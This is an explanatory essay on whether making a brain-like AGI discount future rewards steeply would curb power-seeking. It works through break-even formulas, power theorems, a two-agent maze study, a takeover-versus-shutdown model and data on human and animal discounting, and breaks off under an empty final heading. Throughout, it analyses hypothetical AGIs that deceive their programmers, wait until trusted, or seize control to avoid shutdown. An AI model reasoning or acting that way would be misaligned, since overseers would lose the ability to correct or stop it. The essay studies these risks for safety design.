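# Whether steep discounting in a brain-like AGI would curb long-range power-seeking

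## What would it mean to make a brain-like AGI impatient?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do the full range of things people do with their minds, including long projects such as founding a company and running it for years. One of the oldest worries about AGI is that it might seek power. Money, influence and protection from shutdown help with almost any goal, so an AGI whose goal differs even slightly from what its designers meant might pursue them at human expense. But power usually takes a while to gain, and its benefits come later still. Several writers on AI safety forums have therefore suggested making an AGI impatient, so that it gives almost no weight to distant benefits when it chooses what to do.

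In economics and psychology, *discounting* means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. People, rats and pigeons all do this. That makes the suggestion especially appealing for *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical general AI that learns, plans and gets its motivation by principles similar to the brain's. Such a system might discount as animals do. If it didn't, its designers could add discounting in more than one place, and the choice of place matters.

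### The two-part picture

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, describes such a system in his online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. The third post, *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that doesn't. The first, the Learning Subsystem, makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. Its outputs are noise early in life and gradually become useful with experience. The second, the Steering Subsystem, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and contains circuitry that genes build in advance.

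Among other things, the Steering Subsystem supplies the *reward function*, the built-in rule that scores how well things are going. The reward function is made up of *innate drives*, such as that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. In Byrnes's deliberately oversimplified example, a human brainstem sends a reward for high social status and a squirrel's sends one for burying nuts in autumn, so two roughly similar learning algorithms produce very different animals.

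People can want to get out of debt even though the Steering Subsystem has no concept of debt, because they have a *value function*, a learned estimate of how good a situation or plan is. As the Learning Subsystem comes up with plans, the value function scores each one based on past rewards. A plan that scores well stays in mind and starts to guide action, while one that scores badly gives way to another idea.

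The programmers of an AGI on this pattern could give it any reward function they liked, and the function would not need to copy human drives. Byrnes's examples include a drive to raise a company's bank balance and a drive to invent a better solar cell. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he classes the design as a not-yet-invented form of reinforcement learning, which is learning from reward by trial and error. He expects its safety problems to resemble those of MuZero more than those of large language models. MuZero is a Google DeepMind system that mastered board games and video games by planning with a model it had learned itself.

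Neuroscience supports the learning half of this account fairly well. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) treats it as canonical that brief bursts of dopamine signal the gap between expected and actual reward, and that the brain uses them to correct its estimates of value. The claim that the cortex starts from scratch is more contested. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* praises Byrnes's account as a remarkable synthesis, but in his announcement of the 2026 revision, Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, to disagree strongly. This dispute matters less for the question of impatience than it might seem, because that question depends only on a built-in source of reward and a learned estimate of value, and the dispute doesn't call either into question.

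### Why power needs time to pay

*Power-seeking* here means gaining or keeping resources, influence or freedom from shutdown. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that many different goals give an agent the same reasons to seek power. In the tenth post, *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), Byrnes gives the example of an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open her laptop to reprogram it. The plan "let her" makes a cure less likely, so the value function gives it a lower value than the plan "trick her into leaving me alone". Similar reasoning gives the AGI grounds to seek more money, more knowledge and more copies of itself, although nobody gave it a drive for any of these.

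Byrnes writes that instrumental convergence comes from preferences about the future, and most centrally the distant future ("weeks or months or longer"), because only then do "investments in future options have time to pay themselves back". The case for impatience starts from this condition. An AGI that cares only about the next ten minutes would have no reason to spend them on a campaign for influence that takes months to succeed.

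He then considers removing preferences about the future altogether, but rejects the idea, mainly because the resulting AGI would get little done and a less cautious competitor would overtake it. Impatience is a milder measure, since an impatient AGI still has preferences about the near future and plans for it.

Some philosophers doubt that the problem is as general as this assumes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of the convergence claim establishes a version strong enough to support the fear that AI will disempower humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the claim. It grants that an agent may care about things other than outcomes, and may even dislike power as such. But someone who knows nothing about the agent's basic preferences has no more reason to expect a dislike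 of power than a liking for it, so the agent could still, on balance, lean towards the more powerful position. We can assess the proposal to add impatience without settling this dispute, by supposing that a patient AGI would seek power because power serves its other goals and asking whether a steep enough discount would remove that reason.

### Discount factors and half-lives

The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. At 0.99, a reward one step away keeps 99% of its weight, and a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37%. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) puts the figure at about 0.004% for a reward a thousand steps away.

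The effect of a discount factor depends on how long a time step lasts. A factor of 0.99 halves a reward's weight in about seven seconds if a step is a tenth of a second, but in 69 days if a step is a day. Giving the *half-life*, the delay that halves a reward's weight, avoids this ambiguity.

Multiplying by the same factor at every step gives *exponential discounting*, in which each further unit of delay removes the same fraction of whatever weight remains. *Hyperbolic discounting* follows a different curve, often written 1/(1 + k × delay), where a larger k means more impatience. It falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Two agents can agree exactly about tomorrow and differ beyond all proportion about next year:

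| Discounting | Weight after a day | After a month (30 days) | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, half-life of a day | 0.5 | about 1 in a billion | about 10⁻¹¹⁰ |
| Hyperbolic, weight halved after a day | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Exponential, half-life of a month | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Hyperbolic, weight halved after a month | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

An exponential discounter with a one-day half-life has practically no reason to work toward a reward a year away. The hyperbolic discounter in the row below would still give up an immediate reward for one about 370 times as large a year later, and control over a great deal of money or machinery might well be that valuable.

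The psychiatrist George Ainslie notes in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing* that discount curves other than the exponential tend to cross as time passes, so preferences reverse without new information. For example, the hyperbolic agent whose weights halve after a day prefers 15 units of reward in 31 days to 10 units in 30 days. Thirty days later, it takes the 10 units because they are available immediately, while the 15 are still a day away and count as 7.5.

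*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures power, roughly, as an agent's ability to do well across many possible goals, and proves that how power-seeking an action is depends on the discount factor. When the factor is 1, so that later rewards count as much as immediate ones, staying put is as power-seeking as any other action, since the agent can still go anywhere later. When it is 0, and under some simplifying assumptions, the most power-seeking actions are those that lead to the most possible next states. So even an agent with no patience has a sort of power to seek, but it has no reason to build up options that it could only use much later.

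### Three places to put the impatience

Byrnes's own model contains no impatience of this kind. In the fifth post of the series, *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* (July 2024 revision), he notes that AI textbooks often add time-discounting and that brain circuits may have it too, but he leaves it out for simplicity. Textbook reinforcement learning defines value as the sum of all future rewards, and discounting keeps that sum from growing without limit. Byrnes suspects that the brain's value function instead predicts something closer to the next reward, whenever that comes. Such a prediction doesn't need a discount to stay finite, and taken at face value, it is as high for a treat next year as for the same treat tonight. Anyone who wants a brain-like AGI to be impatient has to add the impatience, and "impatient" could mean any of three things.

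It could mean a discount in the rule that trains the value function. The standard rule is temporal-difference learning, which compares the estimate of value at one moment with the estimate at the next. *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* (2015) gives the usual formula for the error that drives learning:

error = reward now + discount factor × value of the next moment − value of this moment

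Learning stops when the prediction error averages zero. At that point, if no reward arrives now and the next moment is worth 10, a discount factor of 0.9 makes this moment worth 9, the moment before it 8.1, and so on. Animals seem to discount future rewards in a similar way. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) reports that dopamine signals in different parts of the rat striatum discount future rewards over different spans of time. This suggests that a brain has several degrees of impatience at once, with no single setting for an AGI to copy.

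AI engineers routinely discount future rewards because it makes training more stable, and seldom because they want an impatient machine. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* describes the practice as nearly universal, even where the aim is to maximize total undiscounted reward. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (2021) gives an example from simulated robot control, where a common training discount has an effective horizon of about 100 steps but evaluation runs for 1,000.

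In a brain-like design, a training discount might also have much less effect than its numerical value implies. Byrnes argues that learning need not work backwards a fraction of a second at a time. When someone goes upstairs for a sweater, they keep the idea of the sweater in mind the whole way, and the pleasure of putting it on can attach to that idea in a single step. If the discount applies once per learning step, the reward is discounted only once over thirty seconds of stairs, and it might be discounted no more over a year-long plan held in mind as one idea. For the discount to have its intended effect, the designers would have to tie it to elapsed time.

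"Impatient" could also mean that the AGI explicitly discounts later results when it compares plans. It would forecast what each plan leads to and when, reduce the value of each result according to its delay, and pick the plan with the highest total. Researchers have built small planners that work this way. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) gave a simulated agent a range of discount functions and found that the choice of function changed how farsighted the agent was and when it went to collect distant rewards. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shortened a planner's horizon to keep it from relying on long forecasts from a faulty model of the world. Intermediate discounts worked best, and the best discount became weaker as the model improved.

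This kind of discount is the easiest to reason about, and most of the forum proposals seem to assume it. It also fits Byrnes's picture least well, because in that picture a learned estimate scores a plan as a whole instead of listing its results by date. Designers would have to add a way to track when each result is expected.

The remaining possibility is to give the AGI strong immediate drives without any discounting. Pain, hunger or the smell of food can distract from a distant project for an afternoon. From outside, an AGI with such drives might look just like one that discounts steeply. But its estimate of the distant payoff has not shrunk, and once the drive subsides it can go back to a ten-year plan. Immediate drives can even help it stick to a long plan, if the plan is pleasant to carry out. Ainslie would draw the distinction between drives and discounting less sharply. He argues that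 the roles of conditioning, habit and vivid cues, which psychologists have used to explain impulsive behaviour, follow from hyperbolic discounting. Even if he is right about people, an engineer could build either mechanism without the other, and only a discount lowers the value of power that arrives late.

### A short half-life, or a date after which nothing counts

*two stupid ai alignment ideas*, a forum post by a writer from outside the field, proposes using the short half-life for testing. Its example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. The developers let it see a chance to steal resources and make ten extra paperclips, a theft their precautions should prevent. A patient AI does not steal, because the developers would shut it down. It waits until they trust it, and next week it can turn the mass of the Earth into 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips. The developers therefore can't tell from its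 good behavior whether their precautions work.

Now suppose the AI discounts by 35% an hour, a half-life of roughly an hour and 37 minutes. All those paperclips a week away are then worth about 0.0002 of a paperclip today, so the AI takes the ten and gives itself away. But at the same discount, a takeover that needed less than six days would be worth waiting for. The post therefore recommends a steeper discount if a faster takeover seems possible. It also suggests making each additional paperclip worth less than the one before, so that an enormous number of them is less tempting.

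Other versions apply the idea to prototypes in general, with developers lengthening the half-life as they gain confidence. One includes a rule of thumb that an AI will not pursue a takeover that would take longer than about 100 half-lives. All of them sensibly make the discount part of what the AI wants, so the AI does not experience it as a restraint to escape from.

*Can time preferences make AI safe?* proposes an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whose rewards count in full until a cut-off date and not at all afterwards. The post argues that deception takes time, because the AI must think of a scheme and then wait for it to succeed, giving up other rewards in the meantime. If the cut-off comes before the scheme's reward, the scheme is worthless to the oracle, however large that reward would have been. Exponential discounting doesn't guarantee this, because its weights shrink without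 ever reaching zero, so a large enough reward can make up for the delay. The post suggests a further benefit: an oracle that has thought of a scheme too slow for its own use might describe it to its operators, if doing so earned a reward before the cut-off.

The drawback of a sharp cutoff is that nothing before it is discounted. An oracle with a year left to run has a strong incentive to seek power it can use within eleven months, though that incentive weakens as the date approaches. The oracle also has to know the date. The post suggests calibrating some internal process of the AI against real time, or adding hardware that keeps time by a physical process nobody can tamper with, such as radioactive decay.

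## When does gaining power pay for an agent that discounts the future?

An agent that seeks power usually gives up something now in order to have more later. Suppose it can have one unit of reward today, or wait and have G units instead. Under exponential discounting, waiting pays if

G × 2^(−wait ÷ half-life) > 1

Taking logarithms gives the *break-even delay*, the longest wait for which the later, larger payoff still beats the smaller one now:

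break-even delay = half-life × log₂(G)

Each doubling of the reward makes up for one more half-life of waiting. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so it is worth waiting up to about ten half-lives for.

| Gain from waiting (G) | Break-even delay | If the half-life is a day | If the half-life is a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 half-life | 1 day | 1 month |
| 1,000 times | about 10 half-lives | 10 days | 10 months |
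| 1 million times | about 20 half-lives | 20 days | 20 months |
| 10³⁰ times | about 100 half-lives | 100 days | a little over 8 years |

The same formula holds for an agent that earns a steady reward, earns nothing while it takes over, and then permanently earns G times its original reward.

The proposal's best feature is that the longest wait an agent would accept grows only with the logarithm of the gain. Nobody knows how much an AGI would gain from taking over a company or a country, but designers who underestimate the gain by a factor of a thousand underestimate that wait by only about ten half-lives. Errors about speed matter much more, because halving the time a takeover needs does as much to make it attractive as squaring the gain. All this depends on exponential discounting, since a hyperbolic curve flattens out over long delays and makes far longer waits worthwhile.

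### The estimate of 100 half-lives

The forum proposal's rule of thumb is that an AI won't pursue a takeover lasting more than about 100 half-lives. The proposal starts with the Earth's mass, about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, and adds a couple of orders of magnitude for the benefit of making paperclips undisturbed, which brings the gain to about 10³⁰. The arithmetic is right, because 100 half-lives would shrink that gain by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, which is also about 10³⁰. With the proposal's example half-life of one second, no takeover that needs more than 100 seconds would be worthwhile.

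The six-day limit in the earlier example of the paperclip theft comes out the same way, from a gain of about 89 doublings.

Both calculations assume that twice as many paperclips are worth twice as much to the agent. A cap on that value would make the break-even delay much shorter. If paperclips beyond the tenth have no value, and the agent can make one now, the delay falls from 100 half-lives to 3.3. One commenter on the proposal recommended combining a short time frame with a goal capped at ten paperclips.

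A low chance of success gives much less protection. If a takeover has a one-in-a-million chance, the expected gain shrinks by a factor of a million, but the break-even delay drops only from 100 half-lives to 80. The same reply warned about more exotic gambles. An AGI that gave a tiny probability to time travel might spend its resources trying to send 10³⁰ paperclips into the past, where they would not be discounted for delay. The reply suggested building in the belief that such things are impossible.

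### Plans that cost almost nothing

A larger problem is that the agent may have to give up very little to gain power. The forum proposal describes an AI that could start a six-month takeover with a ten-minute phone call but doesn't bother, because it cares so little about what happens in six months. That reasoning works only if the AI has to give something up to make the call. If it can call and still make paperclips at full speed, it will, because even a tiny benefit is better than none. Exponential weights never reach zero, so if a plan requires no sacrifice now, there is no break-even delay beyond which it stops being worthwhile.

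Few plans are completely free, however, and the formula extends to cheap ones. Suppose that preparing the takeover costs the agent a fraction c of its ordinary reward until the takeover succeeds, after which its reward is G times as high. Comparing the discounted streams gives

break-even delay = half-life × log₂(1 + (G − 1)/c)

When c is 1, the agent gives up all ordinary reward in the meantime, and the formula reduces to the original. For a thousandfold gain, a plan that gives up 1% of ordinary reward is worth waiting about 17 half-lives for, instead of 10. A plan that gives up a millionth is worth waiting about 30. An agent with a half-life of an hour would therefore ignore a scheme that took two days, even if the scheme used only a millionth of its effort. Discounting fails suddenly only when the agent gives up nothing, or when the first steps of the plan are rewarding in themselves.

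Another reply was that the answer depends on how fast power grows. The break-even formula assumes a fixed gain after a delay, but money can earn more money, and an AGI can use additional computers to acquire more. Suppose an agent's resources double at regular intervals for as long as it reinvests them. If the doubling time is shorter than the agent's discount half-life, each round of reinvestment adds more value than discounting removes, so there is no break-even delay. If the doubling time is longer, the agent does better to use its resources right away.

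A fund that doubles every ten years would thus attract only an agent with a half-life of more than ten years. A scheme for renting computers that doubled the AGI's resources every week would attract even one with a half-life of eight days. In practice, growth slows as opportunities run out, so the agent would invest until its resources took longer than its half-life to double, and then start to spend. How short the half-life must be to curb power-seeking therefore depends on the fastest growth open to the AGI. A half-life that is safe in an ordinary economy may be too long in one full of fast-growing AI businesses.

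This comparison assumes that the agent must choose between gaining power and earning reward. If the same activity does both, the agent can accumulate power through a series of plans that each cover only a few minutes, and discounting doesn't prevent this.

### Power as a measurable quantity

So far we have had to guess the value of power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines it, and the definition includes the discount factor. The paper uses Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a list of possible states, a reward for each state, and actions that move the agent between states.

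To calculate their measure, which they write as POWER, one draws a reward function at random and finds the most discounted reward that an agent could collect from a given state. One then subtracts the reward of the state itself, because the agent is already there and can't affect it. Averaging over all the possible reward functions gives

POWER = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable value − reward of the present state)

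where γ is the discount factor. The multiplier at the front turns a total into a kind of average reward per step. Without it, a patient agent would appear more powerful than an impatient one merely because it adds up more future rewards.

One of their examples shows what patience changes. Let every state's reward be a random number between 0 and 1, and compare three positions:

- In a shutdown state, the agent can never go anywhere else. POWER is 1/2, the average of a single random reward, whatever the discount factor.
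- In a free position, the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighboring state and remain there. POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two random rewards, again whatever the discount factor.
- In a restricted position, the agent can also stay or move next door, but if it moves, it has to come straight back. POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

For an agent with almost no patience, the restricted position is worth 2/3, the same as the free one, because both offer two choices for the next step and the obligation to come back arrives too late to matter. For an agent with almost perfect patience, the restricted position is worth only 7/12, or about 0.58. The impatient agent therefore has no reason to prefer lasting freedom to temporary freedom, but shutdown is still worse for it than either, because it offers less choice even at the next step.

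Turner and colleagues then ask how many goals make power-seeking the best course. They take a reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way. In suitable environments, the action that keeps more options open is best for at least as many of the resulting goals as the alternative is.

Some of these results hold for every discount factor from 0 to 1, but they require a symmetry in which the set of futures open after one action contains an exact, step-by-step copy of the set open after the other. The paper describes this condition as hard to satisfy. A result that holds for every discount factor also needn't be equally strong for all of them. For example, when the factor is 0 and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, two actions that lead to different single states are equally likely to be best, however many options lie beyond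 those states.

The results that apply to more realistic environments assume an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, which roughly corresponds to a discount factor of 1. Such an agent can ignore any reward it loses on the way to a state, because any finite period is negligible compared with what follows. It therefore tends to move toward the part of the environment that offers the most states to end up in. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach, so most reward functions favor staying alive. By the same argument, most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown.

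It is less clear how far this extends to agents that discount. POWER changes smoothly with the discount factor, so an action that gains strictly more POWER at a discount factor of 1 also does so at factors close enough to 1. The theorem doesn't give a general figure for how close, and it concerns which positions are powerful, not what the best plan would do. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding link for best plans to future work. They only conjecture that, for factors near 1, agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

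Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the argument to many decision-makers that don't act optimally. This makes the theory more relevant to a brain-like AGI, which would learn imperfect plans. The thesis also finds that a greater share of settings lead to power-seeking as the power at stake increases, but it doesn't give a half-life below which the AGI would be safe.

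An impatient agent, in these results, is one that cares little about later rewards. A different agent may care a lot about next year but be unable to plan further than next week. That agent has good reason to collect money and allies, because they are likely to help with whatever comes up. Designers who only limit how far ahead an AGI can plan might therefore encourage the power-seeking that a steep discount discourages.

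### A maze with two agents

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, measured POWER in a small maze of 31 open cells with two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The human agent first learned the best behavior for a range of random goals. The researchers then froze that behavior and let the AI agent learn in response to it, assuming that a powerful AI would learn much faster than people. The two agents' goals were unrelated.

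The researchers compared a discount factor of 0.1 with one of 0.99. At 0.1, a reward loses half its weight in less than a third of a step, while at 0.99 it takes 69 steps. The impatient agents had the most POWER at nearby junctions, where they had several choices for the next move. The patient agents had the most near the center of the maze, where they could easily reach everything else.

At first the agents could pass through each other. The researchers then barred them from occupying the same cell, so one could block the other's way. For each version, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all their possible positions. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tended to be bad for the other.

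| Discount factor | Agents can overlap | Agents can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The blocking rule reduced the conflict between impatient agents, because both lost options when they stood next to each other, so both did better apart. It increased the conflict between patient agents. The AI agent now had its highest POWER in positions where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. The advantage of trapping appeared fairly abruptly, at a discount factor somewhere above 0.9. At 0.9 the half-life is between six and seven steps, about the width of the maze.

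This fits the break-even formula well. The benefit of confining another agent builds up over many steps, so only an agent that values rewards many steps ahead gains from it. But Harris and simonsdsuo mention the 0.9 figure as an informal observation without showing the data, and they describe their conclusions overall as anecdotal. Impatience removed one long-term form of control over the other agent, but it didn't make the agents' interests compatible. The correlation was negative in all four cases, and when the agents could overlap, it was more negative for the impatient pair.

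### When takeover beats the risk of shutdown

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) applies discounting directly to the choice between accepting human control and ending it. In this model, the AGI earns a reward r at every step, with a probability p at each step that humans shut it down for good. It can instead take over, which means giving up one step's reward and taking a one-time penalty C. After that it earns r at every step forever, with no risk of shutdown.

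If it never takes over, the reward from each later step counts for less for two reasons: the AGI discounts it, and the AGI may not survive to receive it. The total value is

r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

so a 1% chance of shutdown at each step has the same effect as an extra discount factor of 0.99. If the AGI takes over at once, the total is

γr / (1 − γ) − C

The risk of being shut down acts as an extra discount on an AGI's future rewards, and a takeover removes that risk. An AGI that already discounts steeply gains little from this, because it gives little weight to the later steps it would lose if shut down.

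When C is zero, the two totals are equal at a discount factor of

(1 − √p) / (1 − p)

which simplifies to 1/(1 + √p). A shutdown risk of 1% per step gives a threshold of about 0.91, or a half-life of a little over seven steps. AGIs more patient than this gain by taking over. Because the formula contains the square root of the risk, cutting the risk a hundredfold, to 0.01%, raises the threshold half-life only about tenfold, to 70 steps.

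Saklakov also calculates how much reward an agent can lose in taking over before takeover stops being worthwhile. The limit is about 49 steps' worth of reward with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk, and less than four with a factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk. The last column of the table below shows the value of taking over minus the value of accepting human control, also in steps' worth of reward.

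| Discount factor | Half-life in steps | Shutdown risk per step | Cost of takeover | Gain from takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 1% | 1 | +47.8 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 1% | 50 | −1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10% | 3 | +0.74 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10% | 5 | −1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 1 | −1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0 | −0.33 |

The last two rows give the strongest support to the idea that impatience curbs power-seeking. Even if there is a 50% chance at each step that humans will shut the AGI down, it won't give up one step's reward to stop them. Saklakov labels the final case "indifferent", but its value is negative, so the AGI would do better to accept human control.

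These rows are also hard to reconcile with another claim in the paper. Saklakov draws on Turner and colleagues to claim that a misaligned AGI will want to remove the threat of shutdown for almost any reward function, and doesn't limit the claim to patient agents. But their broad result about shutdown applies to agents that don't discount, and it covers most reward functions, not almost all. For agents that do discount, the model's threshold is the better guide.

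In the model, if the AGI would gain by taking over, or would at least lose nothing, humans who understand this have a reason to shut it down first, and no stable peace is possible. If it would lose, both sides can safely leave things as they are. Saklakov looks mainly to alignment to make the AGI lose by taking over, but in the model a short half-life would also do this. The shutdown risk depends partly on human behavior. An AGI that expects to be shut down soon has more reason to take over, so it would hold back only if it were even more impatient.

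### Thirty days without reward

The model doesn't specify how long a step is, so the threshold of 0.91 is easy to misread. If a step is a day, the threshold corresponds to a half-life of about a week, and the AGI faces a 1% risk of shutdown each day. If a step is a second, the half-life is about seven seconds, but the AGI faces that 1% risk every second and would probably be shut down within minutes. For a machine that thinks much faster than people, it isn't obvious whether steps should be measured in ordinary time or scaled to its speed of thought. The model also assumes that a takeover takes a single step, always succeeds, and doesn't increase the AGI's reward per step.

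It's easy to relax these assumptions. As an illustration, let a step be a day, with a 1% chance of shutdown each day under human control. Let a takeover need 30 days, during which the AGI earns nothing, with no cost besides the lost reward. If success is certain and the AGI's daily reward afterwards is the same as before, takeover pays when

γ³⁰ / (1 − γ) > 1 / (1 − 0.99γ)

The two sides are equal at a half-life of about 43 days. A less patient AGI would rather take its chances with the humans.

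The 43-day threshold assumes that the AGI gains only safety from takeover. Under that assumption, the result seems reassuring, since 43 days is a fairly long half-life for a system meant to be impatient. The next table shows how the threshold changes if takeover also raises the AGI's daily reward, and if the attempt has only an even chance of success, with permanent shutdown after a failure.

| Daily reward after takeover | Shortest half-life at which takeover pays, if success is certain | The same, with an even chance of success |
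|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 43 days | 101 days |
| 10 times as high | 8.6 days | 11.8 days |
| 1,000 times as high | 3.0 days | 3.3 days |
| 1 million times as high | 1.5 days | 1.6 days |

The risk of failure more than doubles the patience the AGI needs if it wants only to stay switched on, but barely matters if it stands to gain a thousandfold. In the thousandfold case, avoiding shutdown also matters little, so the half-life it needs is close to what the break-even formula gives, which is 30 days divided by ten half-lives, or three days. A designer who wanted impatience to rule out a month-long takeover would therefore need a half-life of hours or about a day, unless extra resources could do little to advance the AGI's goal.

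### Do the theorems show that patient agents seek power?

The calculations above start from an agent that stands to gain from power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the mathematical results are weak evidence that real AI systems would stand to gain from it. Two of his objections bear directly on discounting. The first is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the system's designers. They show what would follow if nobody exercised judgment over its goals, but developers will exercise some. The second is that a threat matters much less if it has a simple technical fix.

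Designers choose the discount factor, so a short half-life might be a simple fix. If the strongest theorems describe an agent with a discount factor of 1, developers can avoid building that agent. But this helps the case for steep discounting only if the discount factor controls what the AGI wants, and a discount applied only in training might not.

Thorstad's 2026 paper finds that Turner and colleagues give little argument for the step from avoiding shutdown to seizing resources. An agent might want to keep its options open without wanting to disempower humanity, just as most people want money but don't rob banks. Thorstad notes in a footnote that the argument about shutdown relies on a result that assumes no discounting, but he doesn't raise this as an objection. The objection would be serious for an impatient AGI, because neither the proof about shutdown nor the conjecture about resources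 covers an agent whose discounting has a short half-life.

He also offers a puzzle that applies at every discount factor. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favor going there. To reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same is to give up counting options as a way to predict behavior. The puzzle is a good objection to results that count reward functions, but it doesn't affect the break-even formula, which starts from a particular agent's estimate of what power is worth to it.

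Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends a limited version of the claim that they will, without using discounting. Tarsney notes that the earlier theorems assume an agent that adds up discounted rewards over time. His model instead uses decision trees that end in final outcomes, which the agent may rank in any way. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or make them more or less likely. When one position improves on another in every direction, practically any agent will prefer it and will accept at least a small loss or risk to reach it.

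A little power now and a great deal later each offer something the other lacks. The paper proves that no measure of power can rank every such pair in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will choose. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable mainly wants protection against the few bad ones, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the few it likes. Knowing an agent's discount rate, which is part of its goals, can settle such a choice.

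The paper argues more confidently that most agents with a real chance of absolute or nearly absolute power would find it tempting, unless they already expect to do very well without it or seeking it has very large downsides. For an impatient agent, delay is one such downside. With a half-life of a day, a 30-day wait divides the value of everything the agent could do with its power by about a billion. Even complete control at the end of the month can't change what happened in the first week, which is nearly all the agent cares about.

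## How impatient are people and animals, and would that be impatient enough?

An AGI's exponential discounting would rule out a takeover that needs a month only if its half-life were hours, or about a day at most. Experiments on people and animals have produced half-lives from about a second to several decades, and much of that spread comes from how researchers posed the question.

### People choosing between sums of money

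Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, gave the same set of choices to 13,629 people in 61 countries, home to about three quarters of the world's population. Americans first chose between a hypothetical $500 now and $550 in a year. If they took the $500, the later sum rose to $600 and then, if they still refused to wait, to $750. If they preferred to wait, it fell to $510 and then $505. In other countries the immediate sum was about a tenth of the average household's monthly income.

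Under exponential discounting, each of the later sums corresponds to a half-life:

| Later sum as good as $500 now | Half-life |
|---|---|
| $505 | 70 years |
| $510 | 35 years |
| $550 | 7.3 years |
| $600 | 3.8 years |
| $750 | 1.7 years |

Even the most impatient answer shows only that a person's half-life is below 1.7 years, not how far below. To compare countries, the researchers scored how consistently people chose the impatient option across all the questions, from 0 to 19. The average was 10.3, with Japan lowest at 7.1 and Argentina highest at 14.1. But scores varied far more within countries than between them, and nationality never explained more than a fifth of the variation.

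Shorter delays give very different figures. Lukinova, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks*, tested 63 students in Shanghai, who earned real money by choosing between four coins immediately and more coins later. In one task the delays lasted seconds, and students who chose to wait had to watch an on-screen clock until the coins arrived. In another the delays lasted days, and the researchers picked one choice at random and sent the money when it was due.

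The researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to each student's choices. For the average student, a reward lost half its value after about 33 seconds in the first task and about 52 days in the second, which is more than 100,000 times as long. Even so, students who were impatient in one task also tended to be impatient in the other.

People may judge a delay against the others on offer. When the students moved to the task with delays in seconds, they were more willing to wait in the first few trials than later on, as if a few seconds still seemed trivial after they had been thinking in days. Sitting in front of a clock is also unpleasant in a way that expecting a bank transfer isn't. It seems less likely that the students simply read "10 seconds" and "10 days" as the same number, because when Lukinova and colleagues ran another experiment with delays in days and in weeks, people treated seven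 days much like one week.

So humans have no single discount rate for an AGI to copy. If its designers copied the mechanism behind these choices, they might measure a half-life of 33 seconds in a quick test, then find the AGI far more patient when its options were months apart.

### Animals choosing between levers

Animal experiments almost always use delays of seconds. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (2025) describes a typical design, in which a rat learns that one lever delivers one food pellet immediately and another delivers two pellets after three seconds. Experimenters then offer both levers together and vary the amounts and delays to plot a discount curve.

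*Impulsive Choices Emerge When the Anterior Cingulate Cortex Fails to Encode Deliberative Strategies* (2024) reports such a curve for rats that faced delays of up to 16 seconds. The best-fitting hyperbola had a k of about 0.08 per second, so food lost half its value after about 12 seconds. The rats chose the two levers equally often when the delay was eight seconds. Pigeons and monkeys also tend to choose a small reward now over a larger one later, even when waiting would bring them more food overall.

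The difference between "human-style" and "animal-style" impatience, which makes people look hundreds of thousands of times more patient than rats, may come more from the experiments than from the minds being tested. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* (2024) points out that human tasks usually describe the reward and the delay in words, and that often neither is real. Animals have to live through the delay. When Lukinova and colleagues made people do the same, with sounds in place of written offers, coins lost half their value after about 25 seconds. That is only about twice as long as for the rats, although coins and food pellets aren't strictly comparable.

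### Reasons to take the smaller reward

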